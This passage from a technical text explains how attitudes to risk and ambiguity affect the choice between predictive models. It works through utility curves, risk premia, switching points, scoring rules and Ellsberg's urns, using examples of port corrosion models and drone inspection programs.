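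The argument is weaker for a widely used model, because the stake that matters is the total for whoever bears the losses. Suppose a software company worth 50 million euros guarantees model B's expected savings to its customers. With one quay, an error of one standard deviation costs the company 2 million, or 4% of its worth. With 100 similar quays, a wrong corrosion curve is wrong at all of them, so the same error costs 200 million, four times the company's worth.

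### Risks shared among many people

Governments often have a different reason for ignoring risk. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that when the public bears the risk of an investment, the total cost of bearing it is negligible, so the government should judge the investment by its mean. For a small risk and a smooth utility curve, the amount a person would pay to avoid the risk grows with the square of the risk's size. If ten million taxpayers share model B's uncertainty equally, a standard deviation of 2 million euros becomes 20 cents each. Each would then pay a hundred-trillionth of what one person would pay to avoid the whole risk, and together they would pay a ten-millionth of that amount.

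Gallagher and Snow, in a chapter on evaluating public projects, point out that the result depends on the total risk premium becoming small, not just each person's share. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's explanation that the result holds "not because the government is able to pool investments" but because it divides each risk among many people. The result therefore applies even to a single project, without others to offset its losses.

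Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the conditions the theorem requires. The government must take all the benefits and pay all the costs before distributing what is left, the returns must be independent of people's other income, and each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows. They consider the theorem extremely restricted, and object that the returns on infrastructure and basic industries rise and fall with national income. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* also confines the result to benefits that are independent of the risks affecting the whole economy.

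Taxes can create a dependence even where none existed. If the government used a project's returns to lower a proportional income tax, people would gain most from the project in years when they earned most. Foldes and Rees conclude that, apart from some unappealing special cases, the theorem holds only for projects whose returns the government neither taxes nor keeps to pay for other spending. An irrigation scheme fails this condition because it raises farmers' incomes, which the government taxes.

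A corrosion model that a whole country uses breaks several of the conditions at once. If it underestimates corrosion, many quays need closing in the same few years, which raises repair bills and cuts trade while taxpayers are losing income. Each person's share of the cost also does not shrink as the population grows if the infrastructure has to grow with it, as in Foldes and Rees's example of an electricity grid. If a country has one quay for every 20,000 inhabitants, an error of 2 million euros at every quay costs 100 euros per inhabitant, whether the country has one million people or 100 million. Some of the harm stays local, because a town that loses its only quay cannot pass its lost trade on to other taxpayers unless the government compensates it.

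### Repeated choices

The remaining argument is that anyone who makes many choices can rely on the average, because good and bad luck cancel out. Samuelson offered some colleagues a bet on a coin flip, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets gain $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money is about 1 in 2,300.

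Samuelson proved that these two answers are inconsistent for a person who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single flip at every level of wealth the sequence could lead to. After 99 flips, whatever the result so far, this person would refuse the last one, so they prefer 99 flips to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The conclusion depends on the words "at every level of wealth". Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be the best choice for someone who would accept the single flip if they were richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that a person can refuse a single good bet but accept a long series of them without violating expected utility. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found the opposite pattern for the common utility curves on which people mind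 a given risk less as they get richer. With utility equal to minus one divided by wealth, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept one of Samuelson's flips and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $1,102 would take one flip but refuse eleven, because eleven losses would leave them with $2.

Repeating the flip increases the total risk, from a standard deviation of $150 for one flip to $1,500 for 100. The result per flip becomes more predictable, but the person's wealth depends on the sum. Samuelson advised his colleague to ask instead for 100 flips at a hundredth of the stakes, winning $2 or losing $1 on each. Together these have the same mean gain as the single flip, $50, but a standard deviation of only $15. Anyone with a smooth utility curve will accept a bet with a positive mean gain if they can divide it finely enough.

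Dividing a bet in this way works only if the parts are independent. If a national agency used model B at 100 quays and its errors at different quays were independent, model B would have a 97% probability of saving more in total than model A. If the errors were the same at every quay, the probability would be 58%, as it is for a single quay.

The agency could spread that risk by using model A at half of the quays. If the two models' errors are independent, the mean total saving falls from 840 to 820 million euros a year and the standard deviation from 200 to 103 million. An agency with a linear utility would still use model B everywhere, because it has the higher mean at every quay.

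## How a curved utility changes the winner

A concave utility lowers model B's score because of its extra uncertainty, and enough curvature cancels B's lead of 0.4 million euros a year. The port can calculate how much curvature that takes.

### The price of uncertainty

The certainty equivalent of an uncertain saving $X$ is the certain saving $C$ that satisfies

$$u(C)=E[u(X)].$$

Because a larger saving always has a higher utility, ranking models by certainty equivalent gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. The certainty equivalent has the advantage of being in euros. The risk premium is the mean minus the certainty equivalent, or how much of the mean a person would give up to avoid the uncertainty. For Autor's coin flip for two dollars or nothing, the premium is 50 cents with square-root utility, zero with linear utility and minus 41 cents with squared utility.

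The premium depends on how sharply the utility curve bends. The second derivative $u''$ measures the bend, but it doubles if someone doubles every utility, which changes no preference. Dividing by the slope $u'$ removes this problem. The result is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion,

$$r(x)=-\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)},$$

named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. It is positive for a concave curve, zero for a straight line and negative for a convex one. For square-root utility it is $1/(2x)$, which is 0.5 at one dollar and 0.005 at a hundred.

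Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of his 1964 paper, connects this coefficient to the risk premium. The textbook section *Risk Aversion* derives the connection by approximating $u(C)$ in two ways. Let the gamble have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Near the mean, a parabola approximates the utility curve:

$$u(x)\approx u(\mu)+u'(\mu)(x-\mu)+\tfrac12u''(\mu)(x-\mu)^2.$$

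Averaging over the gamble removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean average zero, and turns the squared deviation into the variance. So $E[u(X)]\approx u(\mu)+\tfrac12u''(\mu)\sigma^2$. The certainty equivalent lies close to the mean, so a straight line is accurate enough for it: $u(C)\approx u(\mu)+u'(\mu)(C-\mu)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by the slope gives

$$\mu-C\approx\tfrac12\,r(\mu)\,\sigma^2.$$

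The risk premium is about half the coefficient of absolute risk aversion times the variance. With square-root utility and a coin flip between $100 and $102, the formula gives a quarter of a cent, which is correct. For a flip between $0 and $2, it gives 25 cents, half the true premium, because the formula approximates the utility curve with a parabola that fits poorly over that range.

A rare large loss causes a similar error. Bernoulli's merchant Caius has a 5% chance of losing a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, a mean loss of 500. If he owns 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, he will pay at most 800 to insure it, so his risk premium is 300. Pratt's formula gives 163 because it uses only the variance, and so treats the risk like a symmetric one with the same variance. *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks* (2021) proposes a formula that needs no more information than Pratt's and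 is much more accurate for large risks.

### Exponential and power curves

Two families of utility curve are common in practice. Exponential utility is

$$u(x)=-e^{-ax}$$

for a positive $a$. (For a risk-seeking person $a$ is negative and the minus sign in front disappears.) Its slope is $ae^{-ax}$ and its second derivative is $-a^2e^{-ax}$, so its coefficient of risk aversion is $a$ at every level of $x$. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion.

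Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies all the exponential utilities by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking. The port's analysts can therefore work with savings alone, without knowing the port's total wealth. They can also subtract a cost that is certain, such as the price of model B's sensors, directly from B's certainty equivalent.

But this assumes that a port with ten million euros and one with ten billion dislike the same risk equally. Zeckhauser and Keeler report Pratt's remark that many decision-makers would feel they ought to pay less to insure a given risk if they had more assets. Pratt showed that they will pay less if their coefficient of absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises.

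Power utility has this property. It is

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho},$$

or $\ln x$ when $\rho=1$. Its coefficient of risk aversion is $\rho/x$, so doubling a person's wealth halves it. The number $\rho$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Cramer's square root has a $\rho$ of a half, and Bernoulli's logarithm has a $\rho$ of one. Multiplying every outcome by the same number changes no ranking under power utility, so a person who would stake a tenth of their wealth on a bet when poor would also stake a tenth when rich. The curve is not usable for negative amounts, so $x$ has to be total wealth, or some other quantity that stays positive, and not a saving that might turn into a loss.

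Nau, Jose and Winkler (2009), in *Duality Between Maximization of Expected Utility and Minimization of Relative Entropy*, place both families in a larger one. In it, the reciprocal of the coefficient, which they call risk tolerance, changes by a fixed number of euros for each extra euro of wealth. This number is 0 for exponential utility, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the square root.

### The switching point

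When the posterior is normal and utility is exponential, half the coefficient times the variance is the exact premium, however large the risk. To show this, multiply the normal distribution's bell curve by $e^{-ax}$ and collect the exponents:

$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-ax=-\frac{(x-\mu+a\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}-a\mu+\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The first term on the right describes another bell curve, shifted down by $a\sigma^2$, and the area under it is 1. Only the constants remain, so

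$$E[e^{-aX}]=e^{-a\mu+a^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

This equals $e^{-aC}$ when

$$C=\mu-\tfrac12a\sigma^2.$$

Models A and B are equally good when their certainty equivalents are equal. Solving for $a$ gives the switching point,

$$a^*=\frac{2(\mu_B-\mu_A)}{\sigma_B^2-\sigma_A^2}.$$

For the port this is 2 × 0.4 / (4 − 0.25) = 0.213 per million euros. The certainty equivalents, in millions of euros a year, are:

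| Coefficient of risk aversion | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 8.03 | 8.80 |
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.40 |
| 0.1 | 7.99 | 8.20 |
| 0.213 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 7.94 | 7.40 |

A port with a coefficient below 0.213 should adopt model B, and a port with a higher one should adopt model A. Model A's value barely changes across the table because its variance is a sixteenth of B's.

Few people know their own coefficient, but they can say which bets they would accept. TreeAge's *Risk Preference Function*, a help page for decision-analysis software, measures a person's risk tolerance as the largest $X$ at which they would accept an even chance of winning $X$ or losing half of $X$. With exponential utility, the exact value of $X$ is 0.96 divided by the coefficient, or about 4.5 million at the port's switching point. The port should therefore adopt model B if it would accept a coin flip that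 adds 4.5 million to its yearly result or takes away 2.25 million, and model A if it would refuse.

Logarithmic utility would favour model B. Its risk-aversion coefficient at 8.4 million would be about 0.12 (1/8.4) if the port had no money besides the year's saving, and any other wealth would lower it.

The coefficient has units, so 0.213 per million euros is the same as 0.000213 per thousand. The switching point also depends on the period over which the savings are counted. Suppose the port will keep its model for 20 years, and an error in the model's parameters costs the same every year. Ignoring interest, the total savings have means of 160 and 168 million and standard deviations of 10 and 40 million. The switching point for the total is 2 × 8 / (1,600 − 100) = 0.0107 per million. A port with a coefficient of 0.02 per million would choose model B based on one year's saving but model A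 based on the total. The total is the right basis if the port cares about its finances over the whole period.

Knowing the parameters more precisely raises the switching point. If more inspections halved both standard deviations and left the means unchanged, the variances would fall to a quarter and the switching point would quadruple to 0.85 per million a year.

### Preferring the wider spread

When the coefficient is negative, the premium raises a model's value instead of lowering it, so model B's lead grows with its variance. At −0.2 the lead is 0.78 million, almost twice the difference in means.

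A risk-seeking port might prefer a model with a lower mean than B. Suppose a model C has a mean saving of 7.8 million, the lowest of the three, and a standard deviation of 3 million. C overtakes B when the coefficient falls below 2 × (8.4 − 7.8) / (4 − 9) = −0.24. At a coefficient of −0.3, model C is worth 9.15 million, model B 9.0 million and model A 8.04 million.

A risk-neutral port can choose as a risk-seeking one would if it can undo its choice. Suppose a year's trial reveals exactly what a model saves, and the port can then return to model A, which is worth 8.0 million on average. After the trial the port gets the trial model's saving or 8.0 million, whichever is larger. This payoff is a convex function of the saving, like a risk-seeking utility. It averages 9.01 million a year if the port tries model B and 9.10 million if it tries model C. But model C saves 0.6 million less than B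 during the trial year, so the port would need about seven years to earn this back.

### When attitude to risk hardly matters

If one model has both the higher mean and the smaller variance, the formula gives a negative switching point, so everyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse chooses that model.

A large enough gap in means has almost the same effect. In Kamariotis and Chatzi's vibration test, the one-mass model beat the two-mass model by 0.168 on a scale of 1 minus the normalised error. They report the averages but not the spreads. If the spreads were as unfavourable to the winner as is reasonable to imagine, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the one-mass model and zero for the two-mass model, the switching point would be 2 × 0.168 / 0.0025, or about 134.

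No engineer evaluating a vibration model is that cautious. With a coefficient of 134, a small increase in error would matter about 660,000 times as much at an error of 0.25 as at 0.15. Such an engineer would also refuse to swap a model with a known error for one equally likely to have an error 0.01 lower or 0.005 higher. With a more believable coefficient of 10, the ranking would reverse only if the winner's errors had a standard deviation of at least 0.18, which is more than their mean. So a risk-averse engineer would choose the same model as a risk-neutral one.

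When two models have nearly the same mean, a slight aversion to risk can change the winner. The choice then matters little unless the variances differ a lot. A port with a coefficient of 0.25, just above the switching point, values model A at 7.97 million euros a year and model B at 7.90 million, so choosing B would cost it the equivalent of about 70,000 euros a year.

### A sensitivity check

Analysts can test how far a choice depends on attitude to risk without first measuring anyone's utility curve. Hardaker and Lien (2003), in *Stochastic Efficiency Analysis With Risk Aversion Bounds*, describe a version for comparing farming plans that runs in a spreadsheet. Applied to models, it has five steps:

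1. Keep the list of attribute values that the analysts calculated from each model's posterior samples. No model has to run again.
2. Choose a range of coefficients, from zero up to the highest that the decision-maker could plausibly have.
3. At each coefficient in the range, calculate every model's certainty equivalent from its $N$ samples,

$$C(a)=-\frac1a\ln\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{-ax_n}\right),$$

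and use the plain average at $a=0$.

4. Plot the certainty equivalents against the coefficient, find the highest curve at each point, and note where it changes.
5. Report the switching points, the best model on each side, and a bet that shows what each switching point means.

Hardaker and Lien prefer certainty equivalents to utilities for this because they are easier to interpret and still make sense at a risk aversion coefficient of zero. The idea of reporting the switching point comes from McCarl's *Preference Among Risky Prospects Under Constant Risk Aversion* (1988), which calls that point a breakeven risk aversion coefficient.

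Comparing all the models together can eliminate more of them than comparing them in pairs. Suppose the port also has a model D, with a mean of 8.1 million and a standard deviation of 1.2 million. D beats A at coefficients below 0.17 and beats B at coefficients above 0.23. Neither is better than D at every coefficient, so pairwise comparison keeps D. But B is the best of the three up to 0.213 and A is the best above that, so D is never the best choice. Hardaker and Lien found the same pattern among four invented gambles, where an established pairwise method kept three and their joint comparison kept two.

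One of those two had the highest mean, 154, but could pay as little as 50, while the other never paid less than 100. The preference switched between them at a coefficient of 0.0085, which is a relative risk aversion of about 1.27 at their average payoff. With power utility instead, Hardaker and Lien found the switch at 1.13. The choice between the two utility functions therefore made little difference, and they suggest exponential utility for most cases, provided the stakes are small compared with the decision-maker's wealth.

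Hardaker and Lien (2010), in *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds*, accept a correction to their comparison with the pairwise method. Their check assumes that the decision-maker's coefficient of risk aversion is the same at every outcome, or follows some other fixed pattern, and the pairwise method does not. This difference can change which model wins. Suppose the port's utility is a straight line, except that each euro by which the saving falls short of 6 million counts five times, perhaps because the port has promised that sum to its lenders. Model D is then worth 8.02 million, model A 8.00 million and model B 7.95 million, although no exponential curve ranks D first. B loses because it often falls short of 6 million, and A loses because it has the lowest mean.

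With normal posteriors, the curves in step 4 are straight lines, so two models can switch places only once. Other distributions can produce more than one switch, so the analysts should check the whole range even after finding one.

### The samples in the tail

Step 3 is the weakest part of the check because a few of the lowest samples can determine the average. Exponential utility gives bad outcomes very large negative values. In the port's earlier example, the four samples per model have the right means but give a switching point of about 0.33 instead of 0.213. Four samples are too few to include the worst outcomes under model B, so they make B look safer than it is.

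With 1,000 independent samples from each model, the estimated switching point has a standard error of about 0.036, so it would usually fall between 0.14 and 0.28. The same samples would almost certainly be enough to rank the two means correctly. With 10,000 samples, the range narrows to about 0.19 to 0.24. The analysts should therefore report the switching point with its range, and draw more samples for any port whose coefficient falls inside that range.

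The estimates get worse as the coefficient rises. For a normal posterior, the samples that contribute most to the average lie about $a\sigma$ standard deviations below the mean, as the shifted bell curve in the derivation implies. At 0.213 these are less than half a standard deviation below model B's mean, where samples are plentiful. At 1.5 they are three standard deviations below it, and a set of 1,000 samples typically contains only one or two values that low. Model B is far behind model A at that coefficient, so the error does not change the port's choice. If B's mean were 10.8 million, the switching point would be about 1.5, and 1,000 samples could not locate it reliably.

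A rare disaster makes this much worse. If the one-in-a-thousand collapse costs 500 million euros, model B's certainty equivalent at a coefficient of 0.213 is about minus 460 million. But 37% of sets of 1,000 samples would miss the collapse and give a value near 8 million. Analysts who suspect such a tail can draw extra samples from it and give them less weight in the average, or calculate the disaster's probability separately.

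The figure of minus 460 million is also a reason to distrust the curve. The port would have to accept a certain loss of 460 million euros to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing 500 million. No port would agree to that, even one that turns down moderate bets. When hundreds of millions are at stake, the port should not rely on a constant coefficient that describes its attitude to a few million. It should decide directly what it would pay to prevent the disaster.

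### Scores for models that output probabilities

Some models forecast a probability, such as the chance that a section of quay will need repair this year, rather than a quantity. Analysts often judge such models by the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The choice of score also implies an attitude to risk.

Imagine a bettor who puts a fraction $b_i$ of their money on each possible outcome $i$. A bookmaker who gives outcome $i$ the probability $q_i$ pays $1/q_i$ euros for each euro on it. If outcome $i$ happens, the bettor ends up with $b_i/q_i$ times the starting money. A bettor who has logarithmic utility and accepts a model's probabilities $r_i$ has an expected utility of

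$$\sum_i r_i\ln b_i-\sum_i r_i\ln q_i.$$

Only the first sum depends on the bets. Since $\ln y$ is never more than $y-1$,

$$\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{b_i}{r_i}\le\sum_i(b_i-r_i)=0,$$

so the first sum is largest when $b_i=r_i$. The bettor divides the money in the proportions the model gives, whatever the odds. When outcome $i$ happens, their utility is $\ln r_i-\ln q_i$, which is the model's log score minus a number that is the same for every model. Ranking models by log score is therefore the same as ranking them by how well this bettor does.

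The difference between two models' total log scores over a set of test cases is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the results are under one model as under the other. Friedman and Sandow (2006) proved in *Utility functions that lead to the likelihood ratio* that a bettor's average utility ranks models by their likelihood ratio if and only if the utility is logarithmic, in a slightly generalised sense.

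For a bettor with power utility, the best bets are proportional to $r_i^{1/\rho}q_i^{1-1/\rho}$, or to $r_i^{1/\rho}$ when the odds are even. At even odds, a bettor with square-root utility ($\rho = 1/2$) squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. A bettor with $\rho = 2$ takes their square roots and rescales those, which gives more cautious bets.

Suppose a bold model gives each of a quay's 20 sections a 95% chance of needing no repair, and a cautious model gives each a 70% chance. Seventeen of the sections turn out to need no repair. The table shows the certainty equivalent, as a multiple of the starting money, of betting at even odds on a section picked at random.

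| Bettor's utility | Bold model | Cautious model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square root ($\rho=0.5$) | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Logarithm ($\rho=1$) | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Minus the reciprocal ($\rho=2$) | 1.08 | 1.12 |

The least risk-averse bettor does better with the bold model, and the other two do better with the cautious one. The bold model gave each of the three repairs only a 5% chance, and the more a bettor dislikes large losses, the more those three mistakes count.

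The bookmaker's odds can also change the ranking, unless the bettor has logarithmic utility. If the bookmaker gave a 95% chance of no repair, as the bold model does, a bettor using that model would have no reason to bet, and the model's value would be exactly 1. With square-root utility, the cautious model's value would be 1.006, making it the better model.

*Scoring Rules, Generalized Entropy, and Utility Maximization* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2008) works this out for all utility curves with linear risk tolerance. For each curve, the most the bettor can expect to gain equals a measure of the distance between the bettor's probabilities and the bookmaker's, and each measure corresponds to a scoring rule. The quadratic score, which adds up the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, comes from square-root utility when the bettor pays for the bets from other money that they value linearly.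 This score ranks the bold model first here, with an average squared gap of 0.138 against 0.150.

Utility can also affect how a model is fitted. In *Learning Probabilistic Models*, Friedman and Sandow (2003) choose a model's probabilities for an investor who will bet on them. They balance agreement with the data against agreement with a benchmark model, then keep the version with the highest expected utility on new data. A standard method keeps the probabilities as close to the benchmark as the data allow. Their method reduces to this one only if the investor's utility belongs to a logarithmic family.

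Neither score need match the port's interests, because the port isn't betting. If, as before, repairing a section costs 1 million euros and neglecting one that needs repair costs 5 million, a risk-neutral port repairs a section when the chance that it needs repair exceeds 20%. With the cautious model, the port would repair all 20 sections for 20 million. With the bold model, it would repair none and pay 15 million for the three that needed repair. The cautious model has the better log score, but using it would cost the port 5 million more.

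## Uncertain parameters and chance outcomes

Model B's standard deviation of 2 million euros describes only parameter uncertainty. Even if the analysts knew every parameter exactly, the savings would still vary from year to year with the storms and the traffic, and this remaining randomness is called outcome chance.

The difference is easiest to see with a model that either succeeds or fails. Suppose the port wants a program to steer an inspection drone under the quay. A flight succeeds if it brings back a usable survey, and each program has an unknown success rate $\theta$. In trials, one program succeeded on 90 of 100 flights and another on 19 of 20.

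If the port starts by thinking every success rate equally likely, its posterior after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is proportional to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$. Statisticians call this a beta distribution. Its mean $m$ and variance $V$ are

$$m=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},\qquad V=\frac{m(1-m)}{s+f+3}.$$

The 100-flight program has a posterior mean of 0.892 and a standard deviation of 0.031, compared with 0.909 and 0.060 for the 20-flight program. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use the same kind of posterior to estimate how often a language model refuses a harmful request. They send each request several times because the model's answers vary.

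### A single flight

If the port needs only one flight, the probability that it succeeds is the success rate averaged over the posterior, which is $m$. With $u_s$ for the utility of a success and $u_f$ for that of a failure, the expected utility is

$$m\,u_s+(1-m)\,u_f=u_f+m\,(u_s-u_f).$$

Success is better than failure, so the bracket is positive and expected utility rises with $m$. It does not depend on the variance $V$. Everyone who maximises expected utility therefore chooses the program with the higher posterior mean, however much they like or dislike risk. The program that has flown 100 times has a 10.8% chance of failing on this flight, compared with 9.1% for the other, even though its longer record might make a cautious engineer feel safer.

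Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives the same answer, because it only replaces $m$ with a weight $r(m)$ that rises with $m$. So even someone who makes the Allais choices should pick the 20-flight program.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, makes the same point about failures of nuclear power plants. An analyst who is unsure of a probability and can get no further information should use the mean of its possible values as the probability of a single occurrence.

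The result also requires exactly two possible outcomes. If a flight could end in a good survey, a poor one or a lost drone, one program might produce more good surveys but also lose more drones, and the choice between programs would then depend on the port's attitude to risk.

### A thousand flights

Now suppose the port will use the program for $n$ flights. Let $X_i$ be 1 if flight $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each $X_i$ has variance $m(1-m)$. If the port knew the success rate, the flights would be independent. But it does not, and a success on one flight is evidence of a high rate, which makes success on another more probable. Two flights both succeed with probability $E[\theta^2]=m^2+V$, so their covariance is $V$. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of flights, so the number of successes has variance

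$$n\,m(1-m)+n(n-1)\,V.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of flights and the second with its square. For 1,000 flights the figures are:

| | 100-flight program | 20-flight program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected successes | 892 | 909 |
| First term of the variance | 96 | 83 |
| Second term of the variance | 933 | 3,590 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 61 |
| Standard deviation if the port knew the rate was $m$ | 10 | 9 |

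Nearly all the spread comes from parameter uncertainty. With this prior, the two terms are equal when a program makes four more flights in service than it made in trials, which is 104 flights for one program and 24 for the other. Beyond that number, the port's uncertainty about the success rate contributes more than chance variation between flights. Chance variation averages out over many flights, but an error in the estimated rate affects every flight. Another 80 trials of the program tested on 20 flights would reduce its standard deviation over 1,000 flights to about 30.

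Attitude to risk can now change the choice. With exponential utility for the number of successes, the port switches to the 100-flight program when its coefficient of risk aversion reaches about 0.0095 per success. A port with this coefficient would barely accept a coin flip that adds 100 successes or removes 50, and a more cautious port would refuse it. The formula for normal posteriors gives a switching point of 0.0128, which is too high because the 20-flight program's posterior has a long tail of low success rates.

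### Curvature from the task

Suppose a survey needs ten flights and is worthless unless all ten succeed. If the success rate is $\theta$, the chance of completing the survey is $\theta^{10}$. This is convex in $\theta$, so uncertainty about the rate raises the average chance of completion. The 100-flight program completes the survey with probability 0.34 and the 20-flight program with probability 0.45. If each rate were known to equal its posterior mean, the probabilities would be 0.32 and 0.39.

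The 20-flight program also has the higher mean, so it would win this comparison even without the curve's effect. But it would even beat a program that had succeeded on 92 of 100 flights. That program's mean is slightly higher, 0.912 against 0.909, but its chance of completing the survey is only 0.41.

If one good flight out of three is enough, the chance of completing the survey is $1-(1-\theta)^3$, which is concave in $\theta$. The 100-flight program then fails 1.6 times in 1,000 and the 20-flight program fails 2.0 times in 1,000, so the port should prefer the 100-flight program even though its mean is lower.

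Neither result depends on the port's attitude to risk. Each survey as a whole either succeeds or fails, so the one-flight argument applies, and every utility function favours the program more likely to complete the survey. An analyst who saw only the port's choices between success rates might still call the port risk-seeking for the first survey and risk-averse for the second.

Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, measured such a curve for a military planner, with the reliability of a proposed combat vehicle as the attribute. The planner chose between a vehicle of known reliability, such as 0.8, and a gamble that gave a reliability of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. For a single mission, a known reliability of 0.8 and a gamble with an 80% chance of perfect reliability give the same chance of success, so the curve would be a straight line. But the army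 planned to give a brigade several hundred vehicles, and losing the gamble would mean that none of them worked.

The planner's utility equalled the reliability up to 0.7, then jumped to 0.93 at 0.8 and was 0.92 at 0.9. Singpurwalla concludes that this planner saw little to gain above 0.8, and that generals' demands for reliabilities like 0.999 are unwarranted. The curve is rough, since utility should not fall as reliability rises. The curve also changed when the gambles were between neighbouring reliabilities instead of between 0 and 1, because the planner took those gambles more readily.

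### Ellsberg's urns

Many people feel that an uncertain chance that averages 50% is worse than a known 50% chance, even for a single use. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people may choose this way deliberately. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if one ball drawn from the urn is the chosen colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the known urn when betting on red, and also when betting on black. No probabilities fit both choices, because red and black in the unknown urn cannot both have a probability below a half.

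Ellsberg's other example has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so Savage's sure-thing principle requires the same preference in both pairs. Savage himself violated the principle when Ellsberg tried the bets on him.

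Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against the usual preferences. He compared two packages of bets. The first gives a bet on red if the coin lands heads and a bet on black or yellow if it lands tails. The second gives a bet on black for heads and a bet on red or yellow for tails. Both packages win with probability 50% whichever ball is drawn, yet someone with the usual preferences likes each part of the first package better than the matching part of the second. Ellsberg replied that combining the bets in this way changes the problem.

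### Two curves instead of one

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a theory that allows Ellsberg's choices. It uses one curve, $u$, for outcomes and another, $\phi$, for the average utilities that different parameter values imply. With the posterior as the person's beliefs about the parameters, the value of an option is

$$\int \phi\!\left(\int u(x)\,p(x\mid\theta)\,dx\right)p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

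To calculate it from posterior samples, the analysts average the utility over chance outcomes for each sample, apply $\phi$ to that average, and then average the results over the samples. The shape of $u$ describes the person's attitude to known chances. If $\phi$ is concave, the person is ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike not knowing which average utility is the right one. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

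Suppose an urn of 100 balls holds either 25 or 75 red ones, with the rest black, and the person thinks the two cases equally likely. With a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a bet on red has an average utility of 0.25 or 0.75. If $\phi(z)=-e^{-\alpha z}$ with $\alpha=2$, the bet is as good as a known 44% chance of winning. The same is true of a bet on black, so whichever colour they bet on, the person prefers an urn known to hold 50 of each.

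In an earlier draft, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. First, the person maximises expected utility for lotteries with known probabilities. Second, the person maximises expected utility, perhaps with a different utility curve, for bets on which probabilities are right. Third, the person values any option as if it were a bet that pays, for each possible set of probabilities, the option's certainty equivalent under that set. Ambiguity aversion then means being more risk-averse in bets about the probabilities than in ordinary lotteries.

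Bets on which probabilities are right can be hard to settle, because the true probabilities may never be known. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the formula from preferences over ordinary options rather than such bets. They study the case where the person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities, as enough flights would reveal a program's success rate.

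The port's exponential curve is a $\phi$, because the analysts applied it to the average yearly saving that each posterior sample implied, which had already averaged out the year-to-year variation. In the formula, $u$ is a straight line and $\phi$ is the exponential curve. The switching point of 0.213 therefore measures only the port's dislike of parameter uncertainty, not its dislike of variation between years. A curve applied to the average errors in the vibration test would also measure only dislike of parameter uncertainty.

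The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose that savings vary from year to year around their average, with a standard deviation of 3 million euros under model A and 1 million under model B. If a port with a coefficient of 0.5 applies its curve to the averages, it values A at 7.94 million and B at 7.40 million, as before. If it applies the curve to next year's actual savings, the variances are 0.25 + 9 = 9.25 for A and 4 + 1 = 5 for B. It then values A at 5.69 million and B at 7.15 million, so it chooses B.

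Over a long period the two methods give similar results. If the years are independent, the variance of A's total saving over 20 years is 100 from its parameters and 180 from its good and bad years. For B the figures are 1,600 and 20. The switching point for the total is then 0.0119 per million, compared with 0.0107 if the analysts ignore the year-to-year variation. A port that cares about its total over many years can therefore apply an ordinary utility curve to each sample's average without much error, even if it is not ambiguity-averse, but a port that cares about each year's result cannot.

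### The objection from compound lotteries

The unknown urn is a compound lottery, in which one chance event decides the odds of another. The usual rule is to reduce it to a simple lottery by multiplying the probabilities through. With the urn that holds either 25 or 75 red balls, the chance of red is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75 = 50%. Someone who accepts those probabilities and still pays more for a bet with a known 50% chance seems to be making a mistake. In the smooth theory, only a person whose $\phi$ is a straight line always follows the rule.

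Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a best guess of 20% is less well informed than a known chance of 20%, and that a person may want to be more careful with the guess. They concede that it is debatable whether people ought to break Savage's principle. Their theory has an awkward consequence when a coin chooses the colour. The bet then wins with probability 50% whatever the urn holds, so the person with $\alpha=2$ values it at 50%, although they value a bet on either colour at 44%. They would rather let the coin choose than pick a colour themselves, even though they find the two colours equally good. This violates Bottomley and Williamson's principle that someone indifferent between two options should be just as happy to let chance choose between them.

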